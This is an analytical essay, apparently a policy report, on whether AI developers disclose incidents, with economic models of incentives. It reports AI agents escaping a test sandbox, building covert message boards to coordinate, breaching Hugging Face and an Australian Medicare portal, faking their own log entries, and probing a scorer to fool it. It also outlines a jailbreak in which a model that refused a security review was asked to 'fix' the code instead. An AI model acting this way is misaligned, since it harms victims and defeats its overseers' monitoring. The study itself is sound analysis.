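Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who has advised the government, read the report at Anthropic's request and described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but agreed when the researchers asked it to repair the code instead. They then turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs, manually and in several steps. Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

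Nobody was attacked, so this was a flaw found in testing rather than a harmful event. But a model must find a weakness before it can repair it, and *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) notes that an attacker could use the same process to look for targets.

Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. In its tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and every model tested, down to Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. In Anthropic's view, the technique gave access only to routine defensive work that the classifiers were blocking as a precaution, and to none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

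The administration said the warning came from a "highly credible trusted partner" (quoted by CNAS) and maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities. But much of its public case was about Anthropic's conduct. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding, Lawrence (2026) reported for Fox Business in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's first position was that there was no real issue and that it would do nothing. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the matter.

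The two sides also disagree about the hours before the order. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. flyingpenguin's *Amazon Told the White House to Kill Anthropic Fable Model* quotes another official, who told Politico that the controls came only after "begging them for hours". A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no sign that it saw Fable as a threat before the 90-minute ultimatum.

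Most outside specialists who spoke publicly sided with Anthropic on the technical question. Moussouris argued that finding, fixing and testing flaws is the most valuable thing a model can do for defenders, and that removing this ability would make the model worse at defence. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, arguing that Mythos-class models were not uniquely good at such work. Moussouris acknowledged that the other signatories had not read the report, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had. On the day Mythos partly returned, CNAS still described the severity as contested.

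The evidence favours Anthropic's reading, but most of it comes from Anthropic or from an expert it chose. The most useful check came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the department that issued the order. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the suspension and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Officials did not have that result on 12 June. It is hard to tell a company that calls a fault minor because it is minor from one that is protecting a product, and in this case the administration took Anthropic's reassurance as a sign that the company was not being serious.

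### The terms of the models' return

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the blocked request to Opus 4.8. As a result, Fable now refuses more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Moussouris had said that the behaviour could not meaningfully be fixed and that trying would weaken the model for defenders. The claim that it could not be fixed looks too strong, at least for this technique, but the extra refusals support the claim about defenders. In July Moussouris was still complaining of "trigger-happy guardrails" that got in defenders' way.

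The department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic presents the commitments as partly a continuation of existing work. It will give the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and will provide staff to help test them. It will also provide computing power for government research, show officials its reports on malicious use before publishing them, and work towards a voluntary security standard for the industry, while drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon and others.

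The commitment that bears most directly on concealment requires Anthropic to investigate quickly and notify the government when it identifies a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse. Anthropic will then share any new safeguards so that officials can test them independently. This makes silence about a serious jailbreak harder to justify. But Anthropic still decides what counts as significant, and the commitment covers people misusing a model rather than a model misbehaving on its own, so it would not cover the disabled audit log in the invented case.

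### What the suspension cost

Anthropic gave no figure for lost sales in its two announcements about the suspension, but its total revenue sets a rough upper limit. When Fable launched, the company's revenue was running at about $47 billion a year, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*, which is about $2.3 billion over 18 days. Lost sales from the two models must have been much lower, since Fable had been on sale for only three days and customers could still buy everything else.

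*Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) gives the company's sales for the first half of 2026, which includes the entire suspension. Growth slowed in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Fable returned on the first day of that quarter, so sales missed during the suspension can't explain the slowdown, though customers who left and didn't return might account for some of it.

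Investors had more to fear. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, and it would have to tell buyers that the government could switch off its best product at short notice. The forecasting company FutureSearch estimated the effect in FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026):

| Forecast | Before the order | During the suspension |
|---|---|---|
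| Annual revenue rate in May 2027 | $93 billion | $93 billion |
| Market value 90 days after listing, low estimate | $750 billion | $627 billion |
| Chance of listing before 21 May 2027 | 88% | 78% |

FutureSearch gave a 10% chance that the market value would fall below its low estimate. That estimate recovered to about $720 billion once the controls ended, and Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, earlier than FutureSearch had forecast. The estimates are one forecaster's judgements, and the central estimate of market value rose during the suspension, which FutureSearch attributes to another company's listing. Even so, they suggest that the suspension had little effect on expected sales but made the worst case considerably worse.

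The withdrawal also harmed customers. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people, who lost access within hours of the order. Glasswing partners went at least two weeks without a tool for finding weaknesses in important software. The sources contain no estimate of what that access was worth.

### What a developer could learn about q and L

Amazon found this flaw and reported it to the government, so the episode is better evidence about q′ (the chance of withdrawal when an incident comes out some other way) than about q (the chance when the developer reports it). It shows that an outsider's report can lead to a withdrawal within about a day. That makes silence seem riskier, but a developer might also conclude that its own report would trigger the same reaction.

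A developer's conclusion depends on whose account it believes. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. If so, a developer that comes forward early with a remedy faces a q well below q′, and fear of withdrawal becomes a reason to report. A source on Anthropic's side said that the company had notified the government several times about the planned release and heard no objection, yet received a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat. A developer that believes this account will expect little credit for being candid.

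The episode is also evidence about p, the chance that a concealed incident becomes public anyway. Anyone with access to a public model can look for a jailbreak, and Amazon's researchers needed at most two days. With the invented figures for a whole family, a developer loses less by reporting than by staying silent once p passes about 0.43, even without a safe harbour. For many jailbreaks of a popular model, p is probably higher than that. Outsiders are much less likely to notice a model misbehaving inside its developer's own systems, so a developer could become more open about jailbreaks without becoming more open about this kind of incident.

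Anthropic has taken two steps that make Fable jailbreaks more likely to be discovered. It has opened a new programme through which researchers can submit them, and it requires customers to let it keep Fable data for 30 days so that it can investigate them, a policy it says costs it business. A more cynical developer might instead let fewer outsiders test its models.

L, the loss if a withdrawal happens, was probably modest by Anthropic's standards in the end. But a developer has to decide whether to report before it knows how long a withdrawal would last. On 18 June, FutureSearch's central forecast was that Fable would return on 22 July, with a range running to the end of January 2027. The suspension was at the short end of that range, partly because engineers could train a classifier to block a known technique. If a model had deceived its operators unprompted and nobody knew why, Anthropic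 might have had no such fix to offer, and the loss could have been far larger.

Anthropic's dispute with the administration makes it harder to apply the case to other companies. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the administration had ordered federal agencies to stop using them. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that the administration's open hostility to the company raised serious questions about its motives (*Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*). A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute was completely unrelated. Official caution was not limited to Anthropic, since OpenAI also had to put a model through government reviews that month, which it called unsustainable. Still, a developer on better terms with the White House might reasonably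 estimate a lower q for itself.

Developers continued to disclose incidents publicly in the weeks after the June order, so it did not silence the whole industry. Either their estimates of q did not rise very far, or other reasons to disclose mattered more. However, published reports cannot show how many incidents stayed private.

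## How developers disclosed the AI incidents of 2026

If fear of withdrawal makes developers hide incidents, the cases that came to light in the second half of 2026 should show some signs of it, such as developers not looking for incidents, reporting them late or leaving out the worst details. The fullest record concerns OpenAI. On 8 July, a week after Fable 5 returned to service, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own using tools) began escaping from an isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. By 13 July they had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and taken credentials, private data and code.

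### The victim's notice and OpenAI's first statement

Hugging Face itself found the intrusion, with software that uses AI models to pick out suspicious signals from its security records. It published a notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July, three days after the last significant attack. The company wrote that an autonomous AI system had reached some of its internal datasets and several credentials. It advised users to replace their access tokens and said it had reported the attack to law enforcement. It did not know which model was responsible.

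OpenAI did not know either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. Two days later a security alert about OpenAI's research systems led its staff to investigate, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. When they told Hugging Face, its investigators had already found the address of an OpenAI server. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident the next day.

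OpenAI disclosed the incident quickly, one day after its discovery, but by then it had very little to gain from silence. Hugging Face held evidence pointing to OpenAI, so p, the chance that a concealed incident comes out anyway, was close to 1. This quick disclosure is therefore weak evidence about what OpenAI would do with an incident that only it could see.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to the public, alongside a more capable "pre-release" model, and said it had reduced their safeguards for the test. A week later it clarified that the second model was an internal prototype it had never meant to release. The 21 July statement did not mention that OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier. OpenAI called its findings preliminary and promised a technical report, but other companies wanted more details immediately. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI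 release more details* (2026) noted that neither company had given the exact date of the attack and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions.

In its first statement, OpenAI also wrote that the models had broken in to obtain solutions to the test. Outside investigators later found that the agents could already produce the answers and attacked mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could fool it. For anyone deciding whether to trust related models, an agent that studies how to deceive its examiner is more worrying than one that steals answers.

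### Signs that OpenAI missed

OpenAI published its full account on 26 August, in a technical report and a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents had been leaving one another messages since May in a service meant only for installing software packages. Staff saw signs of trouble three times before the attack on Hugging Face.

| Date | What staff saw | What happened next |
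|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July alert were unaware of the message board |
| 27 June | Agents in a hacking test using the package service as a message board and a route into the network | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An administrator-level takeover of the package service | Staff took the service offline and rebuilt it, and tests resumed on 7 July |

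The second of these is the hardest to excuse, because the test continued after responders had worked out what the agents were doing. OpenAI disclosed this in the body of its technical report but omitted it from the blog post and from the report's table of key events. Anyone who read only the blog post would know about the sighting in late May and the alert in July, but not about the decision in between to let the test run.

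OpenAI had a routine for handling security flaws, and it responded faster to that part of the problem than to the rest. On 6 July it told JFrog, the company that makes the package software, about the flaw its agents had exploited. It seems to have treated the takeover mainly as a software flaw, fixed it and started again. The agents found a new way out within about a day. OpenAI has since admitted that it should have responded sooner to some early signs, and is writing rules on which model behaviour staff must escalate and who can stop a run.

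OpenAI also had monitoring software that checks a model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. It used this software on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Instead, it learned of the breach about a week afterwards. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, put this delay first among the report's findings.

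### Six days inside OpenAI

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research published their own findings on the same day, in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, instead of the two days originally planned. OpenAI invited them back after they raised questions about the data, and the number of agent transcripts they could read grew from about 285 to about 1,300. They identified roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and found that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth about $400,000.

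OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with them on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked to add. Those dates excluded both the sighting in late May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. They included the alert of 27 June, but the questions did not cover OpenAI's handling of it, the adequacy of OpenAI's safeguards, the origin of the behaviour in training, or whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern. The investigation therefore provides strong evidence about what the agents did, but almost none about what the company knew and when.

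OpenAI could also redact anything that was not already public, apart from a general description of the terms. The investigators' private version had over a hundred direct excerpts from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased others. Their report states at the top that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions. This assurance is more credible than OpenAI's own would be because the investigators had seen the originals, but it can only cover the questions they were allowed to ask.

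In a footnote, METR acknowledges that its investigators knew a critical report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive claims, and few investigators would have admitted this. METR has no product to protect, but it depends on companies for access, so the fear that disclosure would harm a developer too much influenced the drafting of even an independent report.

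Other limits on the investigation were unintentional. Agents had learned to fake entries in their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained fakes. As far as the investigators could tell, these were all small experiments. There was also so much material that the three researchers had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

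### Which models OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI shut down all work on the internal model's family by 23 July, except for one little-used version that it found and stopped on 29 July. It also stopped training and using the model's derivatives, and locked the weights in restricted storage. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold at the end of August. OpenAI withdrew the whole family voluntarily, but the family had no customers.

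GPT-5.6 stayed on sale throughout. METR attributes about 5% of the agents in the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and nearly all the rest to the internal model. One Sol agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server, and another copied private data into a public dataset. OpenAI argues that the product should be treated differently because customers get it with filters and standing instructions that the tested copies lacked. In a test that the company built after the attack, its production setup could cut a model's tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the model available, but OpenAI did not have this result when it first left the model on sale, and the outside investigators had no mandate to check it.

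In June, Fable 5 went offline for 18 days after Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak in a test, with no victim. When agents broke into another company, the public model involved stayed online. A developer could infer from this that q, the chance that a report leads to withdrawal, is lower than the Fable order suggested, but the two cases differ in too many ways to establish why only one led to withdrawal.

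### The Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI next disclosed a breach that the victim had not detected. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. The government does not believe that the agent reached personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August. The company's security team found it while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face attack.

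OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 29 days after that record and 12 weeks after the breach. Its five-paragraph email went to an inbox where members of the public send security tips. Staff opened the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office did not hear for nine days.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. He said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that the way it gave notice was unacceptable (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). OpenAI apologised five days later, explaining that the model was internal and lacked the safeguards of its public products (Xinhua, *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system*, 2026). It also agreed to send its chief strategy officer before a parliamentary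 committee (SBS News, *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites*, 2026). The government set up a taskforce and gained another argument for the AI safety law it hopes to introduce in 2027.

OpenAI waited because it wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. It has rightly conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026)). Services Australia confirmed the flaw within days of reading a short email, so a short email in August would have worked just as well, and the flaw would not have stayed open for another month. Worry about tipping off attackers can justify keeping such a flaw from the public, but it hardly justifies keeping it from the server's owner.

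The Australian government caused part of the delay in telling the public. In the tabled messages, government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before ministers were ready to.

Still, OpenAI voluntarily disclosed an incident that its victim might never have discovered. This is the best evidence in the OpenAI record against the prediction of concealment, but it is weaker because the agent ran on a model that OpenAI did not sell, so disclosure put no product at obvious risk. Also, after July, security consultants, outside investigators and journalists were looking into the behaviour of OpenAI's agents, which must have raised the company's estimate of p.

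### Google, Anthropic and the events that outsiders found

Google's case looks worse on timing. Its Gemini models carried out intrusions during an outside test, and the public learned of them nearly two months later, after a newspaper asked Google about them. Confirming the intrusions to a reporter was better than denying them, but it leaves open whether Google would have announced them unprompted.

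Anthropic voluntarily published incidents from its models' security exercises, including one that its first scan of its records had missed. The company had no obvious motive for the omission, since it was searching for such incidents and was willing to publish them. Some of the gaps in other developers' disclosures are probably also accidental.

Outsiders reported incidents that no developer had announced. Some came from tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models, and others from data gathered by Transluce, a non-profit research lab. METR cites the institute's report on unsanctioned behaviour in cyber tests as evidence that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. This would be important news for a developer that had seen OpenAI's account and assumed the fault was specific to OpenAI's training.

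These findings show that a list of developers' announcements is incomplete. The missing events were not necessarily concealed, since a developer may not have known of an event or may have thought it too small to publish.

### Failing to look, and waiting

OpenAI running tests with its monitors off is the clearest example of a developer not looking for problems. The economic models discussed earlier predict that a company will avoid looking when a bad result would hurt it more than a clean one would help. But nothing OpenAI has published suggests that it left these tests unmonitored for fear of what it might see. It had focused its monitoring where it expected trouble, mainly on its own staff's coding work, and it regarded the test environment as sealed. Before the decision of 27 June, responders had looked and understood a good deal but underrated what they had found, so a failure to look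 cannot explain that decision.

After the attack, OpenAI searched much harder for incidents, and its experience shows why a company might prefer not to. Its review of old runs found the Medicare breach, which led to a public rebuke from a prime minister, an apology and a parliamentary hearing. If OpenAI had limited its review to July, it might have avoided all three. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for every training run and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools, so it should expect to find more incidents than a rival that monitors less.

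The length of a disclosure delay depends on which event it is measured from. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack one day after identifying its agents' involvement, but eight weeks after an internal team first saw the behaviour behind the attack. OpenAI would easily have met a deadline in July that ran from when it understood what had happened, and such a deadline would reward companies whose staff are slow to understand.

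OpenAI took one day to go public about an attack whose victim was already investigating, and 29 days to notify a victim that suspected nothing. Incentives to conceal incidents would produce this pattern. An honest company might also act this way if, in the middle of the largest investigation in its history, it treated live credentials for another company's servers as an emergency and a portal of health-spending statistics as a lesser matter. The dates alone fit both explanations, but an early notice would have taken almost no work, which counts against OpenAI.

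### Narrow answers and mild words

On 28 July OpenAI wrote that "no models planned for upcoming release were involved in exploiting Hugging Face". Nothing published since contradicts this, but the statement was narrowly worded. GPT-5.6 Sol was involved, but it was already on sale and so was not "upcoming". On 19 July, agents running on an internal model from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next model, had also used keys left behind by the earlier agents to regain administrator access to OpenAI's package service. The statement did not cover them because they attacked OpenAI rather than Hugging Face. OpenAI may not have known about them when it wrote the statement. It disclosed them four weeks later in its technical report, adding that the internal model's later training differed from Astra's. For a customer judging the model family, the 19 July attack was still more relevant than what OpenAI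 had said on 28 July.

The blog post of 26 August does not mention the Medicare breach, although OpenAI's security team had recorded it two weeks earlier. The post was about a different incident, and disclosing the breach then would have exposed a government server with an unfixed flaw. Both are fair reasons to omit it. Still, readers could not learn from OpenAI's fullest public account, or from an independent report that did not cover other victims, that agents had also broken into a government system.

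Wording can soften an account without making any of it false. OpenAI headed its first statement "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation", which left unclear whose models had attacked whom, though the opening paragraph explained it. The email to Services Australia described a "security vulnerability" and said that a model had "identified a way" to make the server carry out instructions, much the same terms a researcher would use to report somebody else's bug. The email also said that the model had read internal files and created one of its own, and it offered a briefing. The phrasing may have contributed to the agency spending its first days checking a "potential vulnerability".

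OpenAI described the Hugging Face attack in harsher terms over time. By late August it was calling the incident a "warning shot" that should never have occurred, and describing the agents' behaviour as misaligned. A company trying to play down an incident would be more likely to soften its language.

The firmest finding about mild wording concerns an Anthropic risk report rather than an incident. Anthropic published the report in August 2026. METR reviewed it in November and concluded that it understated how much AI was accelerating the company's own research. Anthropic had given METR access to internal data, so METR could compare the report with evidence that other readers lacked. Such acceleration is hard to measure, and the understatement may not have been deliberate. Without similar access, outsiders can't tell whether a report's calm tone is justified.

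### Changes that users cannot see

A quiet patch is the hardest form of concealment to document because it leaves outsiders with little evidence. Most people use advanced models through a developer's servers, where the developer can change the weights, standing instructions or filters without changing the product's name. Answers to the same question also vary between attempts, so a user would have to run the same tests many times before and after a change to detect it, and would need to have started before there was any reason for suspicion. Even then, the tests might show that the model had changed without showing why.

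Anthropic restricted Fable 5's help with AI research, and at first users could not see the restrictions. A researcher who got a poor answer could not tell a deliberate limit from an ordinary failure. The restrictions were a policy about what the model should be used for, and there is no sign that Anthropic was covering up an incident. The example shows only that a developer can change what a leading product does for its users without disclosing the change. A developer that wanted to remove a dangerous fault without admitting to it could use the same means.

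OpenAI's repairs in early July had an effect closer to that of a quiet patch. The company closed the route its agents had used and told the software's supplier, but it did not make the agents' behaviour public until after the Hugging Face attack. By OpenAI's account, the leaders in charge had not grasped the significance of that behaviour, so they could not have been hiding it. The repairs still had one of the drawbacks of a deliberate quiet patch. They closed the way out that staff had found, but the models still tended to look for one, and no outside specialist had the chance to point this out before the tests resumed.

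### Motives, and the incidents missing from the record

Several of these disclosures went beyond any legal requirement, and some were expensive. OpenAI gave outside researchers unredacted transcripts and reported that its pauses in training had significantly delayed its research. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due for release in October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI looked for a fault and gave up a launch when it found one, which counts against any simple claim that developers always give in to commercial pressure. But the loss was limited to one model and some weeks, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and kept its existing models on sale.

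The hardest test of a developer's honesty would be a serious fault, visible only to the developer, in a model family that earns much of its revenue. Neither of OpenAI's two break-ins comes close to this. Hugging Face had its own evidence, and the agents in both cases ran wholly or mainly on models that OpenAI did not sell. The theory predicts fairly open behaviour in such conditions, with some delay and careful phrasing, and OpenAI behaved roughly this way. Its conduct fits the argument about incentives but does not support it much, because a basically honest company under strain could have behaved the same way.

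Researchers cannot calculate a rate of concealment from public incidents alone, but they could roughly estimate the total number of incidents from two independent searches of the same logs. Suppose each search found 20 incidents, and 10 of them appeared in both. The second search would have caught half of the incidents found by the first, which suggests that it caught about half of all incidents and that the total is about 40. Anthropic's discovery of an incident that its first scan had missed is a small example of what a second search can add. But the developers hold the logs, and so far they have decided who may search them, for how long and between which dates.

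## Why rivals may exaggerate an incident, and how severity can be checked

Developers decide who may search their logs, so regulators depend heavily on outsiders who test the models themselves. Rival AI companies are among the best equipped to do this, but they gain if their reports take a competitor's models off the market. The prospect of a family-wide withdrawal therefore gives rivals a reason to exaggerate an incident, as well as giving the developer a reason to play it down.

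### What a rival can gain

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains why a company might prefer to raise its competitors' costs rather than undercut their prices. A company that undercuts its competitors loses money now in the hope of profiting later. A competitor with higher costs sells less straight away, so the company gains even if the competitor survives. Regulation can raise those costs. For example, a compulsory product standard may shut competitors out while costing the company almost nothing.

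In their model a dominant firm faces many small competitors. The tactic pays if it raises the market price by more than it raises the firm's own average cost. When the competitors' marginal cost (the cost of supplying one more unit) goes up by m and the dominant firm keeps its output unchanged, the price rises by

m / (1 + e / ((1 − s)k))

Here s is the dominant firm's market share, e measures how strongly customers' demand responds to price, and k measures how strongly competitors' supply responds to price. If s is a half and e and k are both 1, a $9 increase in competitors' costs raises the price by $3.

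Telling an official about a competitor's fault takes little effort, so even a small gain would make it worthwhile. In the invented case, withdrawal of the whole family costs the developer 6 billion dollars. If one rival gained a third of that, wording that raised the chance of withdrawal from 30% to 40% would be worth an expected 200 million dollars to the rival.

A rival that exaggerates an incident also takes a risk, because its own models may have the same fault or soon fall under the same rules. After the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, an official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. A competitor about to reach that level would have faced the same requirement.

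### Why an interested party's word carries less information

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied how a well-informed adviser communicates with a decision-maker whose interests are somewhat different. They found that the adviser can credibly indicate only a range in which the truth lies, and that advice can be more informative when the two parties' interests are closer.

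Suppose a rival knows an incident's true severity, which is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 10, and reports it to an official who does not. The official wants a response that matches the severity, the rival wants one that is a point stronger, and each one's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the gap between the actual response and the one it wants. If the official believed exact figures, the rival would add a point. The official would expect this and subtract a point, and the rival would then add more. The rival can credibly convey only whether the severity is above or below 3, and the official responds at the middle of the reported range, 6.5 or 1.5. When the severity is exactly 3, the rival wants a response of 4, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by misreporting. A rival that wanted a response only 0.2 points stronger could credibly distinguish five ranges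 of severity, and one that wanted a response at least 2.5 points stronger could convey nothing.

Officials who take the rival's figures literally will overreact. If they understand the rival's motives, their estimates of severity will be right on average, but they will respond to an incident of severity 4 exactly as they would to one of severity 9.

These results apply to claims that nobody can check, which economists call cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, the kind Grossman's apple sellers made. A jailbreak report contains both kinds of claim. Anyone with access to the model can check whether a prompt works, but how much the output would help an attacker is a matter of judgement and so is easier to exaggerate.

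### Amazon's interests

Amazon, whose report led to the June order, had unusually mixed interests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share-listing documents describe Amazon, Google and Microsoft as investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors all at once.

Most of Amazon's financial ties to Anthropic gave it a reason to protect the company. Amazon had invested $18 billion by the end of June, and Anthropic had agreed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years (EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026)). Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon booked a $16.8 billion pre-tax gain on its holding in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic projected in its S-1 filing that Amazon would own 14.7% of the company after the listing. At the $965 billion valuation of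 Anthropic's latest funding round, that stake would be worth about $142 billion, so each 1% fall in Anthropic's value would cost Amazon about $1.4 billion. Amazon says more than 100,000 customers also run Claude models through its cloud.

However, Amazon has agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, $35 billion of it conditional, and OpenAI has promised to spend an additional $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over eight years. Amazon also builds its own Nova models, which had struggled to attract attention (The News). Customers who lost Fable might have moved to OpenAI's models or to Nova. But they could also have moved to another Claude model, and Amazon's gains from a withdrawal seem unlikely to have matched the risk to its stake.

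The available evidence about Amazon's motives supports the same conclusion. Amazon warned Anthropic first, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials that other developers' models worried him too. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a Politico source who said that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. Herrera and Nolan found it unclear whether Jassy expected export controls to follow. Much of this comes from people familiar with Amazon's side, who may have wanted to make the company look good.

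Nobody has shown that Amazon exaggerated. Katie Moussouris, the outside specialist who read its report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. If she is right, the overstatement came later, in conversations or inside the government. There is no public record of what Jassy told the Treasury Secretary. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the other, unnamed companies that called officials were customers, competitors or both.

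The bypass was made to sound worse by a Semafor report, cited by Nolan, that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations.

### Other accusations of exaggeration

People other than commercial rivals also gain from a dramatic finding. Soon after Fable 5's launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced that he had "liberated" it and posted screenshots. Anthropic replied that Fable had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources (SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*). Pliny's reputation depends on breaking models, and Anthropic's sales depended partly on Fable's safeguards, so both stood to gain if people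 believed their version.

Critics also say that developers exaggerate the dangers of their own models. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it used public fear to win rules in its own favour. Salop and Scheffman's argument makes the strategy plausible, since a large company can afford to comply with rules more easily than a small one. But Sacks was criticising Anthropic's campaign for regulation, and his accusation is not evidence that the company inflated a particular incident.

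Stressing how dangerous its models are can also make a developer less credible when it later calls an incident minor. Anthropic had repeatedly said that the hacking skills of its Mythos-class models made them too dangerous for general release. When it told officials in June that a gap in Fable's safeguards was minor, those warnings gave them reason to doubt the claim.

### When the interested party was right

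A report can be accurate even if the reporter stands to profit from it. On 25 August 2016 Muddy Waters, an investment firm that bets on share prices falling, published a report on security flaws that the security company MedSec had found in heart devices made by St. Jude Medical. Muddy Waters disclosed that it had bet against St. Jude's shares, which fell by as much as 10% that day. The firm predicted recalls and said St. Jude could lose more than half its revenue within two years (The Washington Times (2017)). It also believed the news could wreck St. Jude's $25 billion sale to Abbott, according to Fortune (2017).

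St. Jude had a lot to lose because the devices brought in nearly 46% of its revenue. It called the report false and misleading (Fornell, 2016) and sued. Independent researchers at the University of Michigan supported it at first, saying that the report was flawed and had not proved its claims (Pressman, 2016, *Hacking Report on St. Jude Pacemakers Was Flawed, Researchers Say*). That autumn, however, another outside team confirmed some of the device flaws the report had alleged. A member of that team later described the work in *A few notes on Medsec and St. Jude Medical*.

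In January 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and a Homeland Security team confirmed that the home transmitter that communicates with the implants had security flaws. St. Jude had by then produced a fix, which another security firm checked. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, noted that exploiting the flaw would take considerable skill. The FDA judged that the transmitter's benefits outweighed the risk and did not tell patients to stop using it. Abbott had completed its purchase of St. Jude the week before, and there had been no recall or halt to sales (RAPS, a body for specialists in medical regulation).

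The FDA then criticised the company's response to security risks and to a battery fault linked to two deaths, in a warning letter dated 12 April (*Abbott (St Jude Medical Inc.)*, 2017). St. Jude had commissioned a security analysis in 2014 but left the findings out of its risk assessments, making the risks look acceptable (Walker, in *FDA Warns on Abbott's St. Jude Pacemakers and Defibrillators*). It had also omitted one of the deaths from presentations to managers and medical advisers, according to Fornell (2017).

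In August 2017, a year after the Muddy Waters report, Abbott voluntarily recalled 465,000 pacemakers (Mezher 2017, *Abbott Recalls 465,000 Pacemakers for Cybersecurity Patch*). Patients kept their implants and had the software updated at a clinic. RAPS describes the recall as the FDA's first over cybersecurity.

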